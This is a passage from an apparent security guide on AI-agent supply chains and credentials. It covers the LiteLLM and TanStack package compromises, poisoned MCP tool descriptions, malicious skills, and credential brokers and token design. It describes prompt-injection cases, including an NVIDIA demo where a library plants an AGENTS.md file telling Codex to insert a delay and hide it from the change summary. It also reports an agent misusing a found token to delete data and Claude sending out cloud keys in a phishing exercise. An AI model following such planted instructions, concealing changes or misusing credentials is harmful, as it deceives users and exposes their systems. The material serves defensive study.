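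Nesbitt (2026) notes that many MCP servers, skills and plugins come through the same registries as ordinary packages. They inherit the registries' problems, such as hijacked maintainer accounts, but an MCP server published on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, can also use npm's protections. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* argues that npm took 15 years to build these protections, but it overstates the gap when it says the agent ecosystem has none of them. The gap does exist for a skill copied from a stranger's repository, which can't use npm's protections.

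### A package compromise from upload to quarantine

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets one program use models from many providers. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it:

- 19 March: attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to this point. LiteLLM's maintainers believe that it gave the attackers access to their publishing credentials.
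- 24 March, 10:39 UTC: the first malicious release appeared on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The affected versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and the latter went up at 10:52.
- 1 hour 19 minutes after upload: PyPI received its first report.
- 2 hours 32 minutes after upload: PyPI quarantined the package.
- 27 March: the same campaign reached another package, telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes.

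The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the infected part, but installing 1.82.8 was enough because that version added a file that Python runs every time it starts (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looks like LiteLLM's but isn't. On servers managed by Kubernetes, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a back door on each machine.

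FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers found the attack. Nobody there had chosen to install the new version; an MCP plugin in the Cursor code editor pulled it in as a transitive dependency, a package that another package needs. The malware's startup file launched a second Python process, which ran the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. This was a bug, and better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

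Accounts of the LiteLLM exposure differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says it lasted about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an outside analyst's count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a longer exposure and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figures probably deserve more weight. Neither download count measures infected machines, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly.

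PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. An analyst found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

### MCP servers that change after approval

A local MCP server is usually a package plus a line in a settings file that tells the harness which command starts it. Aguara Watch, a scanning project, found 502 server configurations whose command fetches the newest version from npm without asking for confirmation, so every start of the agent can install an update that nobody has reviewed. Writing `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` instead pins the server's version, but not necessarily the versions of the packages it depends on. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch through such a dependency.

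An update can also change the text that a tool adds to the model's context. A user might approve a converter with a harmless description, and a month later the server could send a poisoned description. If the harness records only that the user approved a tool called `convert_pdf`, it will pass the new description to the model under the old approval. Updates can also add capabilities. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action or a new destination, and recommends blocking the addition until the connector's owner inside the company has reviewed it.

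Anyone who can write the settings line can also run code, and people disagree about who is responsible for that risk. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Ox Security, a software security company, found an application that let its users supply this line. Any command they entered ran on the application's server, even when no MCP server started. Anthropic, which created MCP, called this expected behaviour because the user has to approve the change to the file.

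Anthropic's answer is reasonable for someone configuring their own laptop, since the harness needs a command to start the program. It doesn't work for a hosted service, where a stranger writes the command and the operator's server runs it. Hosted services should never build the command from outside input.

A marketplace listing is weak evidence that anyone has checked an MCP server. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review.

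### Skills, and the pages they link to

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They first searched the skills' scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, such as text hidden from the user or code that reads API keys, and flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each flagged skill in a container holding fake credentials and recorded what it did. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious.

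The 157 confirmed malicious skills make up 0.16% of all the skills and 3.7% of the flagged ones. One was a calculator whose script secretly gave an attacker live control of the user's machine. Others had no hostile code and relied on instructions to manipulate the agent. The count is a minimum, because the researchers didn't run the unflagged skills and stopped each test after 60 seconds. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, so the total could change quickly if one actor starts or stops. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise found that most of 703 malicious skills from another registry came from a few large campaigns.

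Other audits give much higher figures because they use broader definitions. Snyk, a security vendor, found at least one flaw in 36.82% of the skills it scanned, but it counts careless handling of keys and exposure to outside content as flaws. These can cause harm, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

Skills are usually static files updated by hand, so they are harder to alter after approval than an MCP server that fetches its newest version. But a skill can tell the agent to get further instructions from a web page that can change later. The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless-looking skill. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the public record of the skill's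 review. The text reviewers saw stayed clean, and AIR later replaced the content behind the link.

A hash of the skill's files would not have revealed the swap, because those files never changed. Reviewers should either reject skills that fetch instructions while running, or copy the linked text into the skill and review that too.

A skill can also bring in a package that nobody meant to depend on. Aikido found skills in 237 repositories that contained instructions to run a package called `react-codeshift`, which didn't exist. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. The package then got one to four downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills.

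### Project settings that ran before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copies a stranger's repository to review a proposed change. The repository contains a `.claude/settings.json` file that defines a hook (a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment). Claude Code read this file during startup, before prompting the user to trust the folder, so the stranger's command ran before the user could decline.

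Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The fix still relies on the user to decide whether to trust the folder, and few users are likely to read every settings file before deciding.

A compromised package can edit the same files. Borecraft (2026) reports that malware spread in May 2026 through packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project. The malware added itself to the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code, so uninstalling the package didn't remove it. It also installed a program that deletes the user's home folder if someone revokes the stolen GitHub token. Responders therefore have to disable that program before they revoke the token.

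Researchers at NVIDIA combined both risks in one demonstration. A compromised library checked whether it was running inside OpenAI's Codex, then wrote an `AGENTS.md` file, which Codex reads as project instructions. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave it out of the summary of changes. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised dependency. That is true for the machine running the library, where the library could already run any code, but the attack also puts hostile code into the software the user is building. The change appears to come from the user's agent, and reviewers who read only the summary would miss it.

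### What Ox Security's study counted

Between July and October 2026, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results, but several of the percentages describe only components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious.

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
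| MCP servers with code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Skills with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Flagged skills, apparently |
| Skills with code that runs on installation or import | 0% | Flagged skills, apparently |
| Skills that tell the agent to send data out | 44% | Flagged skills, apparently |
| MCP servers with an identifiable source owner | 70% (93% for npm packages) | Not stated |
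| MCP servers on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | Not stated |
| MCP servers malicious in the first version Ox saw | 82% | Not stated, but presumably malicious ones |

The study's 22% figure is the share of flagged MCP servers that were poisoned, not the share of all MCP servers. If Ox had flagged one server in 100, for example, the poisoned ones would be 0.22% of the total. The magazine's account doesn't include the number of servers Ox flagged.

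Ox sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that older tools miss the new attacks. Liu and colleagues independently support the general point, since they also found attacks that consist only of instructions. Skills generally have no installation step in which code could run, so the 0% for skills does not show that their scripts are safe. The scripts can still be malicious when the agent runs them, as Liu's calculator shows.

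If 82% of malicious MCP servers really were malicious from their first version, comparing each new version with the last would miss most of them, because there was no clean version to compare with. "First" here means the first version Ox saw, so some servers may have had a clean version before the study began.

### What signatures and provenance prove

Hashes, signatures and build provenance help a company check where a file came from and whether it has changed, but they don't show that its code is safe. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. If it matches the one the company recorded during its review, the file hasn't changed since. A signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the file. Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and which automated process produced the file.

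On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, without stealing a password. According to hari7261's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)*, they submitted a code change that made TanStack's automated checks store a poisoned file in a shared cache. The project's release process later loaded that file and ran the attackers' code, which used the project's own publishing rights to release the malicious versions.

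Every malicious version therefore carried valid provenance. Patch Day Alert's *The malware was signed. The signature was real. The package was poison* explains that the record correctly showed that the build ran in TanStack's own repository and on its main branch. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

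Provenance is still worth checking because it can expose simpler attacks, such as uploads made with a stolen token. *Last week I told you to check provenance*, from AutoDoc Security Notes, contrasts TanStack with Axios, another JavaScript package, whose attackers used a stolen token to upload malicious versions by hand. Those versions lacked the provenance records that genuine Axios releases carry. The check works only if a project normally publishes these records. LiteLLM adopted the publishing method that supports them only after its compromise, although the malicious version 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub.

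### Admitting a new dependency

A company can apply the following steps before its agents use any new component. The PDF converter serves as the example.

1. Establish who owns it. The company should reach the converter through the publisher's own site, confirm that the package name belongs to the publisher, and name an employee responsible for it. Agents can't be left to do this. In a test described by Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, coding agents installed researchers' code at several Fortune 500 companies, and one of the researchers says that agents don't question what a vendor's documentation tells them to install.
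2. Fix the version and hash of the converter and of every package it needs. A lock file records both. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only versions. For a skill on GitHub, the company should record the commit ID, because the publisher can move a version tag to different code.
3. Delay new releases. PyPI uses three days as its example, and installers such as uv can enforce the delay automatically.
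4. Block scripts that run during installation. Some packages need them to work, so the company has to review and allow those individually.
5. Test it with false data. The company can give the converter invented invoices and a fake API key in a sandbox, then check whether the key or the invoices go anywhere unexpected. A component that behaves well during the test may still change later or wait for real data.
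6. Limit its permissions. The converter needs to read one PDF and return text. It doesn't need the agent's settings file, the document store or the internet.
7. Record the approved name, description and argument list of each tool, and block the tool if any of them changes until someone has reviewed the difference.

OpenAI also recommends keeping an inventory of approved tools and a quick way to disable one. Without an inventory, a company that hears about a bad release has to search every machine for it. Disabling a tool also has to work on copies already installed, because removing a skill from its registry doesn't remove it from users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes cloned skills that became malicious after people had installed them.

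These steps give little protection if the agent can install anything while working. The sandbox can prevent this by allowing installations only from an internal registry of admitted packages.

The table shows what the main steps would have done in three of the cases above.

| Step | LiteLLM 1.82.8 | TanStack | AIR's test skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock versions and hashes in advance | Would have kept the bad version out | Would have kept the bad versions out | No help, because the reviewed files never changed |
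| Three-day delay | Would have outlasted the attack | Would have outlasted the attack | No help, because the linked page can change at any time |
| Block install scripts | No help, because the code ran when Python started | Would have stopped the code running at installation | No help |
| Require valid provenance | No help, without earlier records to compare | No help, because the provenance was valid | No help |
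| Allow only approved network destinations | Would have blocked the upload of stolen data | Would have blocked the upload of stolen data | Would have blocked the linked page, unless its domain was approved |

### Delays and urgent fixes

Locked versions and delays also hold back security fixes. The two risks are easy to compare with invented figures. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and a three-day delay would always catch it. Suppose also that a company is running a version with a known flaw, and that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting it each day. Waiting three days for the fix removes a 0.01% risk but adds one of

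1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

The malicious release would have to be about 300 times as harmful as the flaw to justify the wait. An ordinary update fixes nothing urgent, so delaying it does almost no harm.

Companies should therefore delay installing new releases by default, with an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, skip the delay for security updates by default. Evidence that a fix is urgent should come from a source other than the publisher, such as a public vulnerability database, because an attacker who controls a release can also describe it as urgent. The exception should cover one exact version, and the company should still test that version in the sandbox.

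Pinning a plugin to a specific commit may not work until the agent itself is updated. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, claims that in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini an attacker could swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one even if the user had pinned its commit ID. AIR sells scanners for such plugins, so its account of the severity needs some caution. But AIR says that only an update to the agent fixes the flaw. If so, a company that delayed the update would be relying on a check that didn't work.

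Delaying installation also helps only if somebody finds the malware during the delay. Outside researchers caught the TanStack releases within about 20 minutes, according to devtake, so exposing that attack didn't require a victim. But FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware only because it had installed the package. If everyone waited three days, some attacks would probably take longer to discover, though automated scanners would still examine new releases immediately.

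### Why remote tools cannot be pinned

A company can hash a local tool's files and refuse to run any version with a different hash. It can't check a remote tool this way because the code stays on the operator's server. The operator, or an attacker who has broken into the server, can replace the code between two calls, and nothing in the request or the answer proves which code ran.

The company can still record a hash of the tool's description and argument list, and block the tool if either changes. That would catch a newly poisoned description or an added write action, but not a converter that keeps the same description and starts substituting bank details or saving a copy of every invoice. A version number doesn't help, since the operator's server supplies it. Testing with false data shows only how the server behaved during the test, and an operator could treat a test account differently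 from a paying customer.

The best option for the invoice agent is to run the converter locally, if the publisher offers a local version. If the converter has to stay remote, the company should send it only the invoice being processed and give it no credentials for other services. The company should also treat the returned text as untrusted and take bank details from its own supplier records instead.

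## Making stolen credentials less useful

Anyone with a copy of the invoice agent's API key can use it from any computer for up to 90 days. An attacker can copy the key and call the payment service directly, or steer the agent into making the payment without taking the key. Short-lived credentials, the usual advice, mainly limit how long a copied key works. They do little against steering, because a hijacked agent can get a new credential whenever it needs one.

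### Copying a key or steering its holder

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, KloudStax chief technology officer Vinay Thakker distinguishes how long a credential lasts from whether the agent ever holds it, two decisions that people often merge. A short life limits how long a leaked copy is useful, while keeping the credential away from the agent makes a leak less likely. Neither measure prevents a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

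| Control | If an attacker copies the credential | If an attacker steers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Limits how long the copy works | Little help, because the agent can get another |
| Token tied to a private key | Makes the copy useless without the key | No help, because the agent's own software signs the request |
| Broker that holds the credential | Leaves nothing in the agent to copy | No help unless the broker also checks each request |
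| Token for one service and one action | Limits what the thief can do | Limits the agent, if it can't obtain wider tokens |
| Payment limit at the service | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |

### One payment through a safer design

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay Northgate the $4,950 it is owed.

1. The clerk signs in through the company's login system. Separately, the platform that runs the agent checks which program is running and where, and gives it a short-lived credential in its own name.
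2. The company's authorisation server issues a task token, which names the clerk and the agent and covers paying this one invoice.
3. A credential broker, running where the agent can't read its memory or files, trades the task token for an access token. Only the payment service accepts this token, it permits only creating a payment, and it expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent asks the broker to make the payment. The broker compares the request with the task, attaches the access token and sends the request on.
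5. The payment service checks the token, then applies its own rules about the payee, the amount and the day's total.

OpenAI recommends the same general sequence, with the service authorising the action again at the end. That last check matters because the access token may show only that its holder can create a payment. If a hostile email makes the agent request a $9,450 payment to a stranger's account, the token is still valid, and only the checks in steps 4 and 5 can stop it.

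Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that a click on the agent's own approval screen shouldn't count as authorisation. They want the authorisation server to issue a grant tied to the user's decision, for example after sending a request to the user's phone. They concede that existing protocols don't handle approvals partway through a task very well.

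### Identifying the agent and the user

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity. Companies already identify workloads with systems such as SPIFFE, which would give the invoice agent a name like `spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent`. A SPIFFE system checks evidence about the program and its machine against the company's policy, then issues a credential and renews it automatically, so nobody has to put a permanent password in a settings file.

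An outside service can accept these identities instead of an API key through workload identity federation. Minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026) link to documentation for it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data storage company. But a workload identity establishes only which software is running. A hostile email can hijack an agent without changing its program or machine, so the agent would still pass the identity check.

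The payment service also needs to know whom the agent is working for. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways to record this. Under impersonation, the token names only the clerk, so the service can't tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. Under delegation, the token names both. The access token in step 3 might contain:

- `sub`: the clerk, for whom the agent is acting
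- `act`: the invoice agent
- `aud`: the payment service, the only place the token should work
- `scope`: permission to create a payment
- `exp`: the time ten minutes from now when the token expires

Thakker would give every agent its own identity and add the user's when the agent is doing a task for one person. In that case, the agent could do only what both it and the user are allowed to do. For example, an agent changing infrastructure for an engineer would also carry the engineer's identity. An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole company would act only as itself.

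The token records both names, but the authorisation server or the payment service still has to apply Thakker's rule. Delegation is harder to follow when agents pass work to one another. A token can list earlier agents in the chain, but Jones and colleagues say that services must ignore those names when deciding on access. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation across token types.

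Kasselman and colleagues' proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, so OpenAI's August 2026 guide is out of date in calling it an individual draft. Adoption does not mean that the IETF has approved it as a standard. The requirements described here come from the July version, and the group may change them.

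### Exchanging one token for another

Jones and colleagues define token exchange in a published IETF standard. In step 3, the broker sends the task token to the authorisation server and specifies the service it needs to reach and the actions it needs to perform there. The server checks the request against company policy and returns a different token. In the standard's example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

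The broker should request access to one service at a time. If it asks for read and payment permissions for the document store and the payment service together, it is requesting both permissions at both services. The authorisation server may refuse such a broad request, but a loosely written policy would grant it.

Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorisation server doesn't check who is requesting the exchange, anyone holding a stolen token can trade it for others. The server should therefore require the broker to prove its identity, and check that the task token allows this agent to act for the clerk.

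Scopes are usually too coarse to specify one payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside a service. Each program in a payment service would receive a transaction token instead of the original access token. The transaction token can include the amount, so a thief who finds it in a log can't reuse it for a larger payment.

### Tying a token to a key

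Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative. The software that requests a token creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. With each request, the software sends a signed proof containing the request's address and method, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service receiving the request refuses it if the signature doesn't match the public key tied to the token.

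A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce that proof. But if the private key was stored in the same folder, the thief can copy both. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in protected hardware where possible, which also ties the token to a particular machine.

Hardware doesn't help if the attacker can run code inside the software that uses the key. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that such code can get proofs signed for its own requests, but treat this attack as out of scope. The code can also prepare proofs with future timestamps and steal them along with the token. A service can block these prepared proofs by requiring each proof to include a fresh value the attacker couldn't have predicted.

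The standard proof covers the address of a request but not its contents, such as the amount of a payment. It relies on the encrypted connection to protect the rest. HTTP message signatures, another method in Kasselman's draft, can also cover the contents.

Mutual TLS instead ties the identity check to the connection. Both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. But the broker is a proxy, so it ends the agent's connection and opens a separate one to the payment service. The payment service therefore can't use the agent's certificate on the first connection to verify the agent. Also, one of SPIFFE's three formats for workload credentials is a bearer token, which can be copied and reused.

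### What a ten-minute token saves

A 90-day key is valid for 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes, and a ten-minute token for 10. The longest an attacker can use a credential, if nobody revokes it, is roughly

*T* = *R* + *L*,

where *L* is the credential's lifetime and *R* is how long the attacker can keep obtaining new ones.

| What the attacker has | *R* (minutes) | *L* (minutes) | *T* (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
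| A copy of the 90-day key | 0 | 129,600 | 129,600 |
| A copy of a ten-minute token | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| That token and a usable 90-day refresh token | 129,600 | 10 | 129,610 |
| Control of the agent for eight hours | 480 | 10 | 490 |

Software uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Thakker calls a refresh token stored next to a short-lived token "a long-lived secret by another name". If a thief can use the refresh token, the access token's short life gives no protection. Tying the refresh token to a private key helps if the key is stored elsewhere.

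The last row shows why short lifetimes do so little against steering. An attacker who controls the agent for eight hours can have it request one token after another. A permanent key revoked after the same eight hours would have given the attacker 480 minutes of access, slightly less than with ten-minute tokens. The limit has to be on what the authorisation server will issue for the task.

A thief can also do serious damage with a token that expires in ten minutes. In the earlier example, a ten-minute token with no other restriction would have reduced the worst-case loss from a stolen key from $1.5 million to $500,000, because it would have expired before the clerk's refills on days 30 and 60. The thief could still have paid out the full $500,000 in one request. If the document store allowed 100 downloads a second, the thief could also have copied all 40,000 documents in under seven minutes.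 A token restricted to one invoice would expose only that invoice, however quickly the thief acted.

Short lifetimes also make outages more disruptive. If the authorisation server goes down for longer than ten minutes, every agent that relies on it loses access.

### Why cancelling a token may take time

If the company cancels the clerk's task token at 2:00, one minute after the broker exchanged it for a ten-minute access token, the payment service may still accept the access token until 2:09. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old one doesn't necessarily affect the new one.

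How quickly a cancelled token stops working depends on how the service checks it. Many services check the signature and expiry date themselves, which is quick but doesn't detect cancellation. A service can instead ask the authorisation server about each token it receives. Cancellation then takes effect almost immediately, unless the service stores earlier answers, but every request depends on the authorisation server.

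Kasselman and colleagues also describe systems that warn services when a user's session ends or a token appears stolen. Services that receive a warning are supposed to discard their stored decisions without undue delay. A company should measure the delay by cancelling a test token and timing how long each service keeps accepting it. Stopping work the agent has already started is a separate step.

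### How a credential broker fails

Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have access to any credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it disclose them. A broker achieves this by attaching credentials to requests after they leave the agent. Bu (2026) also points out, in a message to the IETF working group, that the separate component using the credentials can still enforce a narrower policy even if hostile text has hijacked the part of the agent that plans its work.

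A credential broker can block misuse of a credential only if someone has written a policy that defines its permitted uses. Thakker describes a broker that attaches credentials to any request as a confused deputy. If an invoice agent asks such a broker to pay $500,000 to a stranger, the broker supplies the credential and the payment goes through. Worse, a hijacked agent could give the broker the address of the attacker's server, and the broker would send the credential there. The broker should therefore keep a list of the services and actions each credential is for.

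Brokers can also fail by using one identity for every agent. If ten agents share a payment credential, the payment service's logs can't show which one made a fraudulent payment, and cancelling the credential stops all ten from making payments with it. Each agent needs a separate credential with its own limits.

The broker's location also matters. Thakker says that a vault on the agent's own host moves the secret without protecting it. A coding agent that can run any command may be able to read the broker's files if the broker runs under the same account. Putting the broker on a separate machine is the simplest remedy, but a strong boundary within one machine can also work. Anthropic keeps Cowork's credentials in the user's keychain, outside the virtual machine, which receives only a session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke that token without cancelling the user's own.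 This doesn't protect the keychain from software on the host, which includes Cowork's harness.

A related mistake is for a tool that receives a token to pass it on to the next service. Every program along the way could then steal it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the tool exchange the token for a new one intended only for the next service.

### Services that accept only a static key

Some services don't support any of this and issue one API key, which they accept from anyone until somebody replaces it. Kasselman and colleagues consider static keys unsuitable for agents because a key doesn't identify who is presenting it and is awkward to replace. Thakker says that for these services, a proxy that attaches the key is the only way to keep it out of the agent.

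The broker can add restrictions that the service lacks. It could allow the invoice agent to read supplier records but not change them, or refuse any payment above the purchase order. But these restrictions apply only to requests that pass through the broker. Someone who steals the key from the broker or from the service itself can call the service directly and use all the key's permissions.

The company can reduce that risk by using a separate key for each agent and replacing it often. If the service lets a program create and delete keys, daily replacement would cut the exposure window from 90 days to one. Some services also accept a key only from listed network addresses, which makes a copied key much less useful elsewhere. If a service allows payments but offers none of these limits, it makes more sense to keep little money in the account or have a person make the payments.

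### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, is owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift could connect to a company's other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that Drift held for each customer to make these connections.

- March to June: the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to The Hacker News (2025).
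- Later: they entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens.
- 8 to 18 August: they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce customers. Google believed that the thefts lasted at least this long.
- 20 August: Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the alert said nothing about theft.
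- 26 August: Google publicly warned of the campaign.
- By 29 August: Google had found thefts through Drift's other connections, including email, and advised customers to treat all of those tokens as compromised (Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025)).
- 7 September: the link between Salesforce and Salesloft's own sales software, as distinct from Drift, came back into service, as SecurityWeek reported.

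Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to an August report in The Hacker News (2025). By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The attackers stole the records without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, then searched them for more credentials, such as Amazon and Snowflake keys (SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025)). One stolen token could therefore lead to credentials for systems that Drift had never connected to.

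### Which control would have changed the result

Short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped the thefts, because the attackers also took refresh tokens. Cancelling the tokens on 20 August could not protect data the attackers had already exported between 8 and 18 August. Faster cancellation would have required someone to notice the exports sooner.

Tying Drift's tokens to private keys could have made stolen copies useless, but only if the attackers couldn't also reach the keys. If Drift had stored the keys in the same cloud environment as the tokens, the attackers might have stolen the keys too or used them there. Salesforce customers could have limited the damage more reliably with their own controls, such as giving Drift access to fewer records, capping exports or rejecting tokens used from unfamiliar addresses. The right limits would have depended on what each customer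 used Drift for.

CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or what they did in its environment, so nobody outside the investigation can say which control would have kept them out altogether.

Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026 seems to have a fuller public record than any real theft of an agent's credentials that year. In the exercise, Claude sent out cloud keys from a file it could read. If a broker outside Claude's environment had held the keys, the file would have contained none to send. Credentials that expired after ten minutes would have left the recipient little time to use them.

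The PocketOS deletion two months later was real, but the agent misused a token it had found, not a stolen one. A short lifetime might have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it. Restricting the token to its intended purpose, managing web domains, would have prevented the deletion however old the token was.

### The broker as a target

Drift's token store was a valuable target because it held so many companies' credentials in one place. A company that moves its agents' credentials into a broker creates a smaller target of the same kind. In Thakker's view, a proxy concentrates an agent's authority without removing it.

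Moving keys into a broker can still be worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 agents each hold a key with a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. The company would lose one key a year on average. If it moves all 50 into a broker with a 0.5% chance of a breach in a year, the average falls to 0.25. But a breach of the broker would expose all 50 keys at once, which the company might find harder to survive than the loss of one.

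Separate brokers for payments and document access would limit what one breach exposes, provided they don't share an administrator account. A broker that obtains short-lived tokens as needed is also safer than one that stores permanent keys, because a thief who copies its files finds less to use. An attacker who controls the broker can still request new tokens for any agent it serves, so the payment service must enforce its own limits that the broker's credentials can't change.

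## Depending on model and platform providers that may fail

The invoice agent can keep its keys in a broker and its payments under a limit, but it still sends every email and document it reads to the company that runs its model. If an attacker takes over that company's systems, the payment limit caps the loss of money but can't undo the exposure of the documents. Designers therefore need to restrict both what a provider's output can do and what the provider receives.

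### Who handles the agent's traffic

Up to three kinds of provider handle an agent's traffic. A model host runs the model, and an agent platform runs the harness if the company doesn't run its own. A router, or API intermediary, forwards the agent's requests to one or more model hosts. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs and switch between models. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, note that one large router, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

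Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain that a router can read every request and response despite encryption, because it ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another to the model host. The agent can't tell whether the router has changed a response. There may also be more than one router, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that the customer configures only the first.

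| | Model host | Agent platform | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | The whole context of each call | The context, stored files and data from connected services | Every request and response |
| Can alter | The model's output, and which model answers | Instructions, tool calls, results and its own logs | Requests and responses |
| Can store | Prompts and outputs | Session histories, memory and files | Copies of the traffic |
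| Can stop | Calls to its models | The whole agent | Calls to every model behind it |
| Credentials it may hold | The customer's API key | Access tokens for mail, documents and other services | Keys for the model hosts |

All three also receive any password or key that ends up in the context.

A provider can fail by disclosing data, altering output or stopping its service. Altered output can lead to disclosure, as in the earlier invoice example, where a compromised provider had the harness fetch one document after another.

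### Attacks by routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 (2.1%) inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency using a planted private key. The sample came from informal sources, so these rates don't describe established routers.

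Two routers attacked only under certain conditions. A customer who tries a few harmless requests would probably see nothing wrong with them.

An honest operator can also expose its customers through poor security. Liu's group set up weakly secured decoys that handled 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, and 401 sessions were already running autonomously.

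A reseller may also supply a different model from the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each offering a named model, at three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The check is probabilistic and doesn't prove deception. Still, a company that chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection can't rely on that model's published results if the reseller may be supplying a different one.

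### What altered output does to a coding agent

Fu's group measured what happens when an agent receives a tampered response. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, including commands to steal data or install hostile packages, and had a router insert each one into three recorded programming tasks, for a total of 1,200 attacks per configuration. In the subtler versions, the router also rewrote the model's explanation to match the new call.

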